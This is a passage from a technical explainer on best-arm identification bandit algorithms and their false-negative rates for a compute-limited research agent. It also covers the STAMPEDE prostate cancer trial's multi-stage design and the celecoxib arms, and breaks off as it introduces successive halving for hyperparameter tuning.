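Some of that excess is avoidable. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates the ideal division of pulls from the results so far and adjusts its choices to match. They simulated it with δ = 0.1 on four arms with success rates of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4. On average, an elimination rule with separate intervals for each arm used 9,590 pulls, a rule that directly tested differences between arms used 4,516, and Track-and-Stop used 3,968. The lower bound for this problem is about 1,700 pulls, so even Track-and-Stop used more than twice the minimum.

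With five arms at 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19 and 0.18, Track-and-Stop had a larger advantage, using 1,370 pulls against 3,078 for the better elimination rule. Elimination pulls all surviving arms equally often, which wastes pulls when the best arm should get more than its rivals.

But Track-and-Stop can again leave an arm with too few pulls after a bad early estimate. Garivier and Kaufmann address this by pulling any arm that has had fewer than √t − K/2 pulls, where t is the total number of pulls so far and K is the number of arms. With 20 arms and 1,000 pulls, this keeps every arm at about 21 pulls or more. They found that these forced pulls rarely mattered in practice but were sometimes essential.

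Any algorithm needs more pulls when the gap is smaller. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) summarises the known results. When δ is small enough, the best algorithms need H ln(1/δ) pulls, up to a constant factor, and the lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the worse arms.

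For the agent with sixteen ideas and a gap of 0.5σ, Garivier and Kaufmann's formula gives a minimum of about 500 runs for a 5% error guarantee, but the agent has only 64. Even a 30% error guarantee would take at least about 64 runs on average, and the formula doesn't show that any algorithm can achieve that minimum.

### Protecting every good idea

Successive elimination is designed to keep only the best arm. Suppose five of the 20 ideas are good and differ slightly in quality. If the algorithm works perfectly and runs to the end, it keeps one of them and drops the other four, so the false-negative rate among good ideas is 80%. That is a large loss if the gains from all five would add up.

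*Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) studies a different goal, which is to find every arm whose mean is within ε of the highest mean. It also treats a relative version, in which an arm is ε-good if its mean is at least 1 − ε times the highest.

A small change to successive elimination protects all these arms. The agent drops an arm only if its upper bound is more than ε below the leader's lower bound. If every interval contains its arm's true value, any dropped arm is more than ε worse than the best. The same δ already bounds the probability that any of the K arms' intervals fails, so it also bounds the probability of dropping any ε-good arm.

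The extra pulls go to weak ideas, which stay in the search longer. With ε = 0.5σ, an idea that trails by σ is only 0.5σ outside the protected range. The typical number of pulls needed to drop it rises from 138 to about 650, and the worst case from 651 to about 2,990. An idea just outside the range can stay undecided almost indefinitely.

Even-Dar and colleagues also present Median Elimination, an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. It drops the worse half of the arms in each round, and its final choice is within ε of the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm may drop the best arm early, provided that a nearly equal one survives.

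Median Elimination has a better theoretical growth rate than giving every arm the same number of pulls, because the number of pulls it needs per arm doesn't increase with the number of arms. Its constants are too large for this to matter in practice. For rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, its first round alone takes about 306/ε² pulls per arm, while the equal split takes 27/ε² for 20 arms. Median Elimination would need fewer pulls only if there were more than 10³¹ arms.

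Much of that sampling is avoidable in principle. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) proves that, with many arms and small ε and δ, any algorithm whose eliminations are final needs at least about ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) pulls per arm to reach the same goal. With δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5/ε².

Kevin Jamieson and Lalit Jain proposed another compromise in 2018. Their bandit approach to multiple testing limits false discoveries, which are weak ideas that the algorithm declares good, while aiming to find a set share of the truly good ideas. A target of 80% corresponds to a false-negative rate of 20%.

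Such a target can save a great deal of compute because the smallest improvements take the most runs to detect. Suppose four good ideas beat the current recipe by σ and a fifth beats it by 0.25σ. Recognising the fifth takes about sixteen times as many runs as recognising any other, and an agent with an 80% target can stop without it. However, an agent that stops before reaching the target may have missed most of the good ideas, even if nearly all the ideas it declared good are good.

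### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the agent knows σ. Overestimating σ only adds pulls, but underestimating it makes the intervals too narrow. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, an arm's first interval misses its mean about 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.012% if the assumed value is correct.

If the true standard deviation is at least √2 times the assumed one, the error probabilities for successive rounds add up to infinity, so the union bound gives no limit. An agent that estimates σ from three seeds will underestimate it by at least this much about 39% of the time. The algorithm may still work, but the agent can't claim that its error probability is below δ.

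The proof also requires the noise to be independent across runs. If a bug or a fixed set of test questions shifts an idea's score by the same amount every time, more runs only shrink the interval around the wrong value.

If the true means of two ideas differ by 0.1σ, and the measurements of each idea contain a constant error, drawn independently for each idea with a standard deviation of 0.25σ, the measured ranking is wrong about 39% of the time. In those cases, an agent with enough compute will almost certainly drop the better idea, whatever δ it chose.

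*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) adapts successive elimination to corrupted rewards by subtracting the possible bias in each of two arms from the gap between them. If a faulty implementation could shift any idea's score by two percentage points in either direction, the best idea would need to lead by more than four points for extra runs to identify it reliably. The agent would do better to use some of that compute to find the fault.

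Finally, each arm's mean has to stay the same throughout the search. Even-Dar and colleagues state that the bandit model describes a static environment. Research ideas change as an agent debugs and tunes them, so the guarantee doesn't cover ideas that start slowly and improve. If an idea starts out one σ behind the leader, the algorithm will typically drop it after about 138 runs, even if the next repair would have put it in front.

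If the agent repairs an idea in time, the old results no longer describe it, and averaging them with the new ones makes the repaired version look too weak. The agent can instead treat that version as a new arm and average only its new results. The original proof still applies if K included this extra arm from the beginning.

### When compute runs out first

If the budget ends early, successive elimination leaves a set of undecided arms. That set contains the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ.

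The agent with sixteen ideas and 64 runs will almost certainly use all its runs and still have all sixteen ideas in the set. After four runs each, the algorithm drops an idea only if it trails the leader by about 4.5σ or more.

A larger budget can produce a useful shortlist. Suppose an agent has 20 ideas and 1,000 runs. Fifteen ideas trail the best by 2σ and four trail it by 0.5σ. If the averages match the true means, the agent drops the fifteen weakest ideas after about 28 runs each. The remaining 440 runs give the other five 88 more each, which isn't enough to separate them, so all five stay on the shortlist.

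The algorithm can fail to drop other ideas even when the leading one is almost certainly the best. With 20 ideas, gaps of σ and 1,000 runs, each idea gets 50 runs and the algorithm will usually drop nothing. Yet the probability that any other idea has a higher observed average than the best one is about five in a million. An experimenter who knew the gaps could stop there, but the algorithm has to allow for much smaller gaps.

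Even-Dar and colleagues suggest stopping sooner, once the survivors have had enough pulls to measure their means to within a chosen ε. The algorithm then returns the one with the highest average, which is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) uses a similar rule that picks a survivor at random when they are nearly tied. Neither rule provides evidence against the survivors it doesn't pick, so an agent that records them as failures turns undecided cases into false negatives. If the agent saves the whole shortlist, it can resume the comparison when more compute becomes available. If it has to pick a single idea when the budget ends, it needs a fixed-budget rule such as sequential halving.

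## Sequential halving: what a fixed budget can guarantee

A fixed-budget rule uses its T runs and then selects one idea as the best. The simplest version gives every idea the same number of runs. Two widely used rules instead drop ideas along the way, leaving more runs for those that might still be the best.

*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) introduced successive rejects, which tests K ideas in K − 1 phases. Each phase brings all surviving ideas up to the same number of runs and then drops the one with the lowest average result.

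Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced sequential halving, which makes fewer and larger cuts:

1. Divide the budget into log₂ K equal rounds.
2. In each round, divide the runs equally among the surviving ideas.
3. Drop the half with the lowest averages in that round, and continue until one idea is left.

Both schedules depend only on T and K. The two rules only rank averages and never use an estimate of σ, whereas successive elimination loses its guarantee if the agent underestimates the noise.

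### Sixteen ideas and 64 runs again

Suppose the best of the sixteen ideas leads 15 equal rivals by σ, twice the gap in the earlier example. Sequential halving then has four rounds of 16 runs each. For normal noise, direct calculation gives these error rates:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New runs per idea | Chance of dropping the best idea, if it is still in | Chance of having lost it by the end of the round |
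|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5% | 29% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2% | 30% |

The first round drops the best idea only if at least eight of the 15 rivals beat it, and each rival has a 24% chance of beating it. Later rounds are less likely to drop it because the number of runs per idea doubles each round. When the best idea is dropped, it happens more than half the time in the first round, when the agent has seen only one run of each idea.

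An equal split of four runs per idea picks the best one about 59% of the time, compared with 70% for sequential halving. Halving uses 20 runs on the twelve ideas it drops in its first two rounds, while the equal split uses 48 runs on twelve ideas. The equal split's final comparison uses four runs per idea instead of eight.

### More runs in the first round, and old scores

Since the best idea is most likely to be lost in the first round, an agent might move runs into that round. It could run each idea twice in the first round, then give each survivor two new runs in the second round, two in the third and four in the fourth, for the same total of 64 runs. The chance of losing the best idea in the first round falls from 17% to 9%, but the later rounds become less reliable, and the overall chance of losing it rises to 33%.

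The result changes if the agent ranks ideas on all their runs so far. In the standard procedure, each of the two finalists has had 15 runs, but the final choice is based on only eight of them.

| New runs per idea in rounds 1 to 4 | Best idea lost, ranking on new runs only | Best idea lost, ranking on all runs so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 30% | 26% |
| 2, 2, 2, 4 | 33% | 21% |

The figures in the last column are numerical approximations. Early runs are more useful when the agent keeps their scores, because those scores then count in every later decision.

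Theorists discard old scores to make their proofs work. Survivors were selected for high scores, which biases their old averages upwards but doesn't affect new runs. *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Atsidakou, Katariya and colleagues, 2022) notes that discarding scores hurts performance in practice. In its simulations, a version that kept all its observations was among the most accurate algorithms, although it has no proven error bound. Ranking survivors on all their runs works in the sixteen-idea example because each survivor has had the same number of runs.

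Successive rejects keeps old scores and uses more runs before its first cut. With 16 ideas and a budget of 64 runs, Audibert and colleagues' formula for the phase lengths, which rounds up to whole runs, gives every idea two runs at the start. The rule then drops eight ideas one after another, with no further runs in between. It drops three more after the survivors have had three runs each, and the two finalists end up with nine each. The whole search uses 58 runs.

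### The error bound and its hardness measure

Sixteen ideas are much easier to separate than in this example if one rival trails the best idea by σ and the other fourteen trail it by 3σ. Sequential halving then loses the best idea about 2.5% of the time, compared with 8% for the equal split. Halving drops the weak ideas in the early rounds and gives the two serious candidates eight runs each in the last round.

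The standard measure of difficulty for these rules is

H₂ = max over i ≥ 2 of i / Δ₍ᵢ₎²,

where Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the gap between the best idea and the i-th best. It is large if many ideas are close to the best. With 15 rivals at a gap of σ, H₂ is 16/σ². With one rival at σ and fourteen at 3σ, it is 2/σ².

For rewards between 0 and 1, *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* gives the error bound for sequential halving as

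3 log₂ K × exp(−T / (8 H₂ log₂ K)).

The proof goes one round at a time. The best idea is dropped only if about half of the survivors beat it in the same round. If each rival has probability p of beating it, the expected number that beat it is p times the number of rivals. By Markov's inequality, the chance that half of them beat it is then at most about 2p, however many ideas there are. In the first round of the sixteen-idea example, the expected number of rivals ahead of the best idea is 3.6, so the chance of eight or more is at most 3.6/8, or 45%. The true chance is 17%, and the bound is loose in every round.

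Successive rejects has a different bound,

(K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−(T − K) / (H₂ L)), where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

Audibert and colleagues derive it from the fact that the rule has dropped only k − 1 ideas during phase k, so at least one of the k worst ideas is still in the search. If the phase drops the best idea, that idea must have scored no better than one of those k. Dropping the best idea early therefore requires it to score no better than a very weak one, which is unlikely even when each idea has had only a few runs. The phases grow longer as the remaining ideas get closer in quality to the best.

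Neither bound is useful with 64 runs. Suppose there are sixteen ideas, each run either succeeds or fails, and the best idea's success rate is 0.5 higher than every other idea's, so that H₂ is 64. The bound on the error probability is then 11.6 for sequential halving and about 92 for successive rejects. The bound for sequential halving falls below 1 only after about 5,100 runs, and the one for successive rejects after about 900. With many more ideas, sequential halving can have the tighter bound, because its leading factor grows with log K while the other grows with K². The bounds establish that the error probability falls exponentially as the budget grows, but an agent with a small budget has to calculate or simulate its error rate.

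The bounds can also rank the rules in a different order than their actual error rates do. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* concludes from the bounds that an equal split is moderately better than either elimination rule when all rivals are equally far behind. In the sixteen-idea example, halving loses the best idea less often than the equal split with 64 runs, and also with 128 runs, at 13% against 17%. With 256 runs the order reverses, and halving loses it 3.4% of the time against 2.5% for the equal split. The cause is again the first round, which runs each idea only four times and alone loses the best idea 2.8% of the time.

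### The price of not knowing the difficulty

Most of the risk lies in the first round when there are 15 equal rivals, and in the last when there is a single close rival. An agent that knew which case it faced could put most of its budget into the round that matters. Sequential halving gives each round a quarter of the budget to cover both cases and those in between. The number of rounds grows with log K, and so does the extra budget needed for this coverage.

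Carpentier and Locatelli proved that no rule can avoid this cost on every problem. Let H be, as before, the sum of 1/Δ² over the worse ideas. For any rule, there is at least one problem on which its probability of missing the best idea is at least

(1/6) × exp(−400 T / (H log K)),

provided that T is large enough and the rule has to cope with sufficiently hard problems. Leaving out the constants, this is exp(−T/(H log K)). Many theorists had expected exp(−T/H) to be achievable, because in the fixed-confidence setting the required number of pulls grows as H ln(1/δ), without the log K.

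The proof uses a family of K problems. In the first, idea 1 succeeds half the time, and the success rate of each other idea i is lower by a small amount dᵢ that increases with i. Problem i changes only idea i, raising its success rate to dᵢ above idea 1's, so the rule can distinguish problem i from the first problem only by running idea i.

To achieve the exp(−T/H) rate on problem i, where idea i is the best, the rule must give idea i enough of the budget even when idea 1 is the best. Carpentier and Locatelli show that, up to a constant, idea i needs at least T/(2i). The sum of 1/i over all K ideas grows like log K, so with enough ideas these shares add up to more than the budget T. At least one idea therefore gets less than it needs, and in the problem where that idea is the best, the rule misses it more often than the exp(−T/H) rate allows.

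Successive rejects already divides its budget in roughly this 1/i pattern, and Carpentier and Locatelli's result implies that its error rate is the best possible over all problems, up to the constant in the exponent. That constant is too large for the lower bound to be informative at 64 runs. The result also doesn't show that the extra log K factor applies to every problem. Their construction does not produce it for families of problems that are all about equally difficult, and they leave open whether a rule could avoid it there.

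An agent that knows the difficulty H in advance can avoid the factor. Audibert and colleagues analyse UCB-E, which runs the idea with the highest value of its average plus √(a/N), where N is the number of times that idea has been run. If a is proportional to T/H, the error falls as exp(−cT/H) for some constant c. This makes the bonus much larger than in ordinary UCB. Rules with logarithmic regret explore too little for this task. The expected gap between their final choice and the best idea shrinks only as a power of T, while under the elimination rules it shrinks exponentially.

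Audibert and colleagues doubted that an agent that doesn't know H could, in general, solve the problem by estimating it during the search. If the estimate is too high, the bonus is too small, and the best idea stops getting runs if its early scores are unusually low. If the estimate is too low, weak ideas take up runs that the agent needs to tell the strongest ones apart.

In *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023) propose Continuous Rejects, a rule that adapts more than successive rejects does. It can drop an idea after any run if the observed gaps exceed a threshold that it keeps updating. They prove a better error guarantee for it than for successive rejects, and it also performed better in their experiments. The lowest achievable error rate for a given set of gaps was still an open problem at the time.

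### A winner without a confidence level

A fixed-confidence rule such as successive elimination would almost certainly leave all sixteen ideas undecided after 64 runs. Sequential halving always selects one, but its false-negative rate depends on the budget and the gaps between the ideas.

If the best idea leads by 0.5σ instead of σ, the agent drops it within the same four rounds 66% of the time. The agent doesn't know the gap, so it can't tell which of the two error rates applies. If the best idea is already gone, the last round compares two equally good rivals with eight runs each, and one will come out ahead by chance, by 0.4σ on average. That lead may look like a real improvement over the runner-up, but it doesn't show whether the agent dropped something better three rounds earlier.

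An agent can calculate the error rate for several possible gaps before it starts, then decide whether the budget is large enough for the smallest improvement it cares about.

The agent may need only a shortlist of four rather than a single winner, perhaps because it will have more compute next week. It can then run each of the sixteen ideas twice, keep the top eight, run each of those eight four more times, and keep the top four, which uses exactly 64 runs. With a gap of σ, this procedure drops the best idea about 12% of the time, compared with 30% when the agent has to pick one winner.

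### Starting with a prior

Runs are not the only possible evidence. An agent may already have some expectation of how well each idea will work, from published results or from similar ideas it has tried before. Atsidakou and colleagues built this into sequential halving with an algorithm called BayesElim. For each idea, the agent specifies a prior, a normal distribution for its true mean with centre νᵢ and standard deviation σ₀. The algorithm then ranks the ideas by their posterior means, which combine the prior with the scores from the current round. After m runs with scores x₁ to xₘ, the posterior mean is

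(νᵢ/σ₀² + (x₁ + … + xₘ)/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + m/σ²).

If σ₀ equals σ, the prior has the same weight as one extra run that scored νᵢ. A smaller σ₀ gives the prior more weight. BayesElim also allows the noise to differ between ideas, and gives each surviving idea runs in proportion to its noise variance.

The guarantee covers the average error over problems drawn from the prior. For each pair of ideas, the bound contains the factor exp(−(νᵢ − νⱼ)²/(4σ₀²)), so it falls quickly if the prior separates the ideas well. As the budget grows, the bound shrinks only as 1/√T, even though the error on any single problem falls exponentially. This is because some problems contain two ideas so close in quality that no realistic budget can separate them, though choosing the worse of the two matters little.

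Atsidakou and colleagues tested BayesElim on eight simulated ideas whose prior means halved from one idea to the next, with σ = σ₀ = 0.5. Over 5,000 repetitions, it missed the best idea less often than ordinary halving. The advantage shrank with larger budgets and with wider priors. They also used BayesElim to choose among seven planting dates in a crop simulator. It had the lowest error of the algorithms with a theoretical guarantee, although the simulated yields did not follow the normal distribution it assumes.

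In the eight-idea simulation, the true means came from the same prior that the algorithm used, so the prior was accurate on average. A real agent's expectations may be wrong. If the prior ranks two ideas in the wrong order, the prior's term in the proof becomes negative and raises the bound on the probability of dropping the better idea.

The sixteen-idea example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose σ₀ equals σ, all 15 rivals have the same prior mean, and the best idea's true value is again σ higher than theirs.

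| Prior mean of the best idea | Lost in the first round | Lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| σ above the rivals | 3% | 8% |
| Equal to the rivals | 17% | 30% |
| σ below the rivals | 50% | 68% |

In the first round, each idea gets one run and the prior has as much weight as that run, so a prior that is wrong by this much cancels the best idea's whole advantage. The prior has only a ninth of the weight by the last round, but the best idea has usually been dropped before then. More runs per idea in the first round would therefore protect against a wrong prior as well as against noise.

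An agent that is unsure of its expectations can also use a wider prior. Doubling σ₀ reduces the prior's weight to a quarter of a run. This lowers the chance of losing the best idea from 68% to 39% if the prior is wrong, but raises it from 8% to 23% if the prior is right, so the agent gives up most of the benefit of a good prior. The choice matters most for unfamiliar ideas, where the agent has little evidence for its low expectations and the first round may be the only chance to correct them.

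## The STAMPEDE cancer trial: dropping treatments with a limit on false negatives

Sequential halving can't guarantee a particular error rate, because the agent doesn't know how much better the best idea is than the others. Designers of clinical trials have the same problem with new drugs, so they choose the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, then limit the chance of dropping a drug that is at least that good.

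*Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines* (Royston, Barthel and colleagues, 2011) describes the multi-arm multi-stage design, in which researchers compare several treatments with one shared control group at a series of planned interim analyses. They stop recruiting patients to any treatment that shows too little benefit.

Their main example is STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that began in 2005. Men starting long-term hormone therapy joined one of six groups. The control group received standard care. The other five received standard care plus docetaxel (a chemotherapy drug), zoledronic acid (a bone-protecting drug), celecoxib (an anti-inflammatory), or zoledronic acid together with one of the other two.

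### Four hurdles

The researchers measured benefit by the hazard ratio, the rate of deaths or other events in a treatment group divided by the rate in the control group. The target was 0.75 for every treatment, according to *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2009). If half of the control patients were alive after five years, a treatment that met this target would keep about 60% alive.

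Deaths accumulate slowly, so the first three interim analyses used failure-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or kills the patient. Progression included a rise in PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to track prostate cancer. Only the final analysis used overall survival.

| Look | Outcome | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Chance that a drug at the target passes | Highest hazard ratio that passes | Events in the control group |
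|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | 50% | 95% | 1.00 | 114 |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 25% | 95% | 0.92 | 215 |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 10% | 95% | 0.89 | 334 |
| Final | Survival | 2.5% | 90% | 0.84 | about 400 |

The third column is the one-sided significance level and the fourth is the power. The trial assigned two patients to the control group for each patient in any one treatment group. With that ratio, and e events in the control group, the logarithm of an ineffective drug's estimated hazard ratio has a variance of about 3/e. The highest hazard ratio that passes is therefore

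exp(−z √(3/e)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the significance level. At the second look, z is 0.67 and e is 215, which gives 0.92.

A significance level of 50% makes an early look possible, though it would be far too lenient for a final analysis. For a given target effect and power, the significance level determines how many events the researchers need. With 95% power, a first look at the conventional 2.5% level would need about 500 events in the control group instead of 114. Sydes and colleagues accept that many ineffective drugs will pass the early looks, because they can still reject those drugs at later ones.

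Each treatment has to beat the control group by enough, but it doesn't have to beat the other treatments, so all five can pass or all five can fail. Sequential halving, by contrast, drops half of the ideas in every round even if all of them are good.

The 95% applies only to drugs whose effect reaches the target. A drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.85 on both outcomes would fail the third look about a third of the time and the final analysis more than half the time.

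### Dividing the false-negative budget

A drug at the target has a 5% chance of failing each of the first three looks and a 10% chance of failing the last. If the four results were independent, its chance of passing them all would be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77,

so the trial would miss 23% of such drugs.

Each look includes the data from the looks before it, so the results are correlated. The first 114 control-group events make up about half of the 215 at the second look, and the correlation between the two estimates is about √(114/215), or 0.73. A drug that has passed the first look probably didn't have very bad luck in those early events, so its chance of passing the second rises from 95% to about 97%. By the same formula, a drug at the target has about a 10% chance of being dropped in the first three looks, compared with 14% if the results were independent.

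Survival also depends partly on whether the cancer progresses, so the final result is correlated with the earlier ones. Royston and colleagues had to guess the strength of this correlation, but the overall power stays between 82% and 84% over the range they consider plausible. It can't exceed 90%, the power of the final analysis alone. The limit on false negatives is therefore about 17% for each drug.

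That limit on false negatives doesn't cap the chance of dropping at least one good treatment out of several. If all five treatments had the target effect, about four would pass on average. All five would pass with a probability of 39% if their results were independent, and somewhat higher in practice because they share a control group.

### Beta-spending and non-binding rules

STAMPEDE's designers chose the power of each analysis and then calculated the overall probability of a false negative, which statisticians call β. In another method, beta-spending, designers fix β first and then use a function to set how much of it the trial may have used up by each point.

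Suppose a trial allows a total false-negative rate of 10% and the function is 0.10 × t², where t is the fraction of the planned events that have occurred. With three equally spaced looks, the function allows 1.1% at the first, 3.3% at the second and 5.6% at the last. The statistician sets the first hurdle so that a drug at the target fails it 1.1% of the time, and the second so that 3.3% of such drugs pass the first look and then fail the second. The total is 10% by construction, so the statistician doesn't have to multiply the powers and correct for shared data afterwards.

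Royston and colleagues argue that beta-spending delays the interim looks, because it requires more events before the early looks than their own design does. They also object that the available spending functions can't give two looks the same power. However, beta-spending lets a designer use very little of the false-negative budget early, when the results are noisiest.

Both methods produce rules for when to give up on a treatment, which trial statisticians call futility rules. A futility rule is binding if researchers must drop every treatment that fails a hurdle, and non-binding if they may keep one anyway. When statisticians calculate the chance of a false positive, they can count on a binding rule to remove some ineffective drugs at the early looks, but with a non-binding rule they have to assume that every drug might continue to the end.

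*Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* (Blenkinsop, Parmar and Choodari-Oskooei, 2019) simulated a three-stage trial that used the same outcome at every stage. When the researchers dropped every drug that failed a hurdle, a drug with the target effect succeeded 87.7% of the time and an ineffective one 2.24% of the time. When they kept every drug to the end, the rates were 90.0% and 2.50%. Dropping drugs early therefore raised the false-negative rate from 10.0% to 12.3%.

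STAMPEDE's hurdles were guidelines for an independent committee that monitored the data. Sydes and colleagues describe a case where one drug narrowly fails a hurdle, but its combination with a second drug passes. The committee might keep the first drug to learn how much each drug contributes. Keeping a drug that failed can only reduce false negatives, and the limit on false positives still holds if the statistician treated the stopping rule as non-binding. But the committee could also stop a drug that had passed, and the 17% limit on false negatives doesn't account for that.

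### The end of the celecoxib arms

All five treatments continued after the first look in 2010. The second look used data up to February 2011. *Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* (James, Sydes and colleagues, 2012) reports a hazard ratio of 0.98 for celecoxib, which was too high to meet the hurdle of 0.92. In both groups, 51% of patients were free of failure after two years.

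The estimate came from 209 events in the control group and 96 in the celecoxib group. For these counts, the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 1.25, much wider than the 0.90 to 1.06 that James and colleagues report. Even so, a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.75 would produce a result of 0.98 or worse only about 1.5% of the time.

*Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) reports that on 6 April 2011 the trial's steering committee closed both celecoxib groups, one of which also received zoledronic acid, to new patients. Doctors advised the men in both groups to stop taking celecoxib. The committee didn't release the interim results for the combination, because the trial was still recruiting to other groups that received zoledronic acid.

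The researchers continued to follow the men who had already joined. In bandit terms, the dropped arms kept returning rewards, so the researchers could check their decision years later. *Adding Celecoxib With or Without Zoledronic Acid for Hormone-Naïve Prostate Cancer* (Mason, Clarke and colleagues, 2017) reports the results after a median follow-up of 69 months. Each row gives hazard ratios against hormone therapy alone, with 95% confidence intervals.

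| Treatment and patients | Failure-free survival | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib, all men | 0.87 (0.74–1.03) | 0.98 (0.80–1.20) |
| Celecoxib and zoledronic acid, all men | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) | 0.86 (0.70–1.05) |
| Celecoxib and zoledronic acid, men with metastases | 0.77 (0.63–0.93) | 0.78 (0.62–0.98) |

Celecoxib alone was probably not a false negative. The confidence interval for survival excludes the target hazard ratio of 0.75, so the drug was very unlikely to be as good as the trial required. Its early result may still have been unlucky. The long-term hazard ratio for failure-free survival, 0.87, would have passed the second and third hurdles, and a drug with that true value would fail the second hurdle about 31% of the time. If celecoxib had passed, the trial would have recruited more men to a treatment that didn't help them live longer.

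### A lost treatment or a chance result?

It is harder to judge whether the trial was right to drop the combination of celecoxib and zoledronic acid. Among men whose cancer had already spread when they joined, median survival was 55 months with the combination and 43 months in the control group. The hazard ratio of 0.78 was close to the target. If that effect is real, the trial dropped a treatment that would have extended these men's median survival by about a year.

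Mason and colleagues had planned the analysis of men with metastases in advance, which makes it more credible than a subgroup picked out afterwards, but they still treat the result as a hypothesis for future studies. The combination had no clear effect on survival in the whole trial, and the evidence that it worked better in men with metastases than in other men was weak (P = 0.072). The researchers counted any P value below 0.10 as a possible difference between subgroups. They planned to check about nine patient characteristics in each of two comparisons. Chance alone would produce one or two P values that low, and they found two.

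Unequal use of radiotherapy may also have contributed to the difference between subgroups. Among men without metastases, 57% of the control group received radiotherapy to the prostate, compared with 42% of the combination group. Other trials had shown that radiotherapy prolongs life in such men, so the combination may have looked less effective in this subgroup than it was.

The drugs didn't seem to strengthen each other's effect either. In men with metastases, Mason and colleagues estimated separate survival hazard ratios of 0.92 for celecoxib and 0.86 for zoledronic acid. Multiplying them gives 0.79, almost exactly the hazard ratio for the combination. The combination's result could therefore reflect two small, separate benefits. But neither estimate was clearly different from no effect, and both rely partly on the same patients as the combination result.

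This is weak evidence of a wrongly dropped treatment, and a chance subgroup result is at least as plausible. The trial can't rule out that the combination worked, because its confidence interval in all men includes both the target and no effect. Closing the groups early also made the question harder to answer. The control group had 303 deaths at the analysis, compared with the 400 planned for a full comparison, and some men had stopped celecoxib before completing the planned year. Mason and colleagues found no other adequately sized randomised trial of the combination on the trial registers.

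### What the limit depends on

The calculations assume a fair comparison between each treatment and the control group, which requires enrolling patients in both over the same period. When STAMPEDE added the drug abiraterone in November 2011, the researchers planned to compare it only with control patients who joined from then on. That month, they also made radiotherapy compulsory for newly diagnosed men whose cancer hadn't spread. If they had included earlier control patients in the comparison, some of the benefit of radiotherapy would have looked like a benefit of abiraterone.

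The control group also has to be large, because its results enter every comparison. If its patients happen to do unusually well, all five treatments look worse. Sydes and colleagues (2009) found that assigning twice as many patients to the control group as to each treatment gave the most statistical power for a fixed number of patients. A research agent could similarly run its current recipe alongside the new ideas, and more often than any one of them.

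The researchers also have to choose the target and the power before they see any results. In STAMPEDE, each look took place when the control group reached a set number of events, so the staff could plan the looks without knowing how the treatments were doing, and nobody could pick a date that favoured a particular drug.

This kind of planning also shows how small an improvement an agent has enough compute to protect. Suppose an agent has sixteen ideas and wants to keep any that beat its current recipe by σ. If it runs each idea four times and the recipe eight times, for 72 runs in total, a hurdle like STAMPEDE's first one keeps 95% of such ideas and drops half of the useless ones. The same protection for ideas that lead by only 0.5σ takes 288 runs.

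STAMPEDE's planners expected to need 3,411 patients and 82 months if every treatment continued to the end, but 2,738 patients and 66 months if only one treatment continued past the first interim analysis.

Using an early outcome accounts for much of the saving. In simulations by Royston and colleagues, trials that used survival at every analysis stopped ineffective drugs after an average of 49% of the planned events. With an early outcome that occurred twice as fast as death, the average was 21%.

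But the early outcome has to respond to any treatment that improves survival. A drug that prolonged life without affecting failure-free survival would be indistinguishable from an ineffective drug at the first three looks. An ineffective drug has only a 10% chance of passing the third look, so the trial would drop the life-prolonging drug at least 90% of the time, however large its survival benefit.

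James and colleagues cite one such drug, sipuleucel-T, an immunotherapy that improved survival in later-stage prostate cancer without first delaying a rise in PSA. In STAMPEDE, a rise in PSA was the first sign of failure in 78% of the patients whose treatment failed, and celecoxib doesn't act through the hormones that control PSA. Mason and colleagues still consider failure-free survival an acceptable choice for celecoxib, because the drug had little effect on failure-free or overall survival. But when the trial began testing the diabetes drug metformin in 2016, the researchers chose an early outcome that didn't depend mainly on PSA.

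## Hyperparameter tuning: candidates that start slowly

A drug that prolonged life without delaying the cancer's progression would fail STAMPEDE's early checks no matter how many patients the researchers recruited. Machine-learning researchers take a similar risk when they judge a model by its score early in training.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing one combination of settings can take hours or days, so people who tune by hand stop weak runs early. Successive halving, the tuning version of sequential halving, automates this. Every candidate trains briefly, the best fraction trains for longer, and the cuts continue until only a few candidates remain to complete a full run. If a full run takes 81 epochs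 (passes over the training data) and the best third survives each cut, the tuner compares candidates after 1, 3, 9 and 27 epochs.

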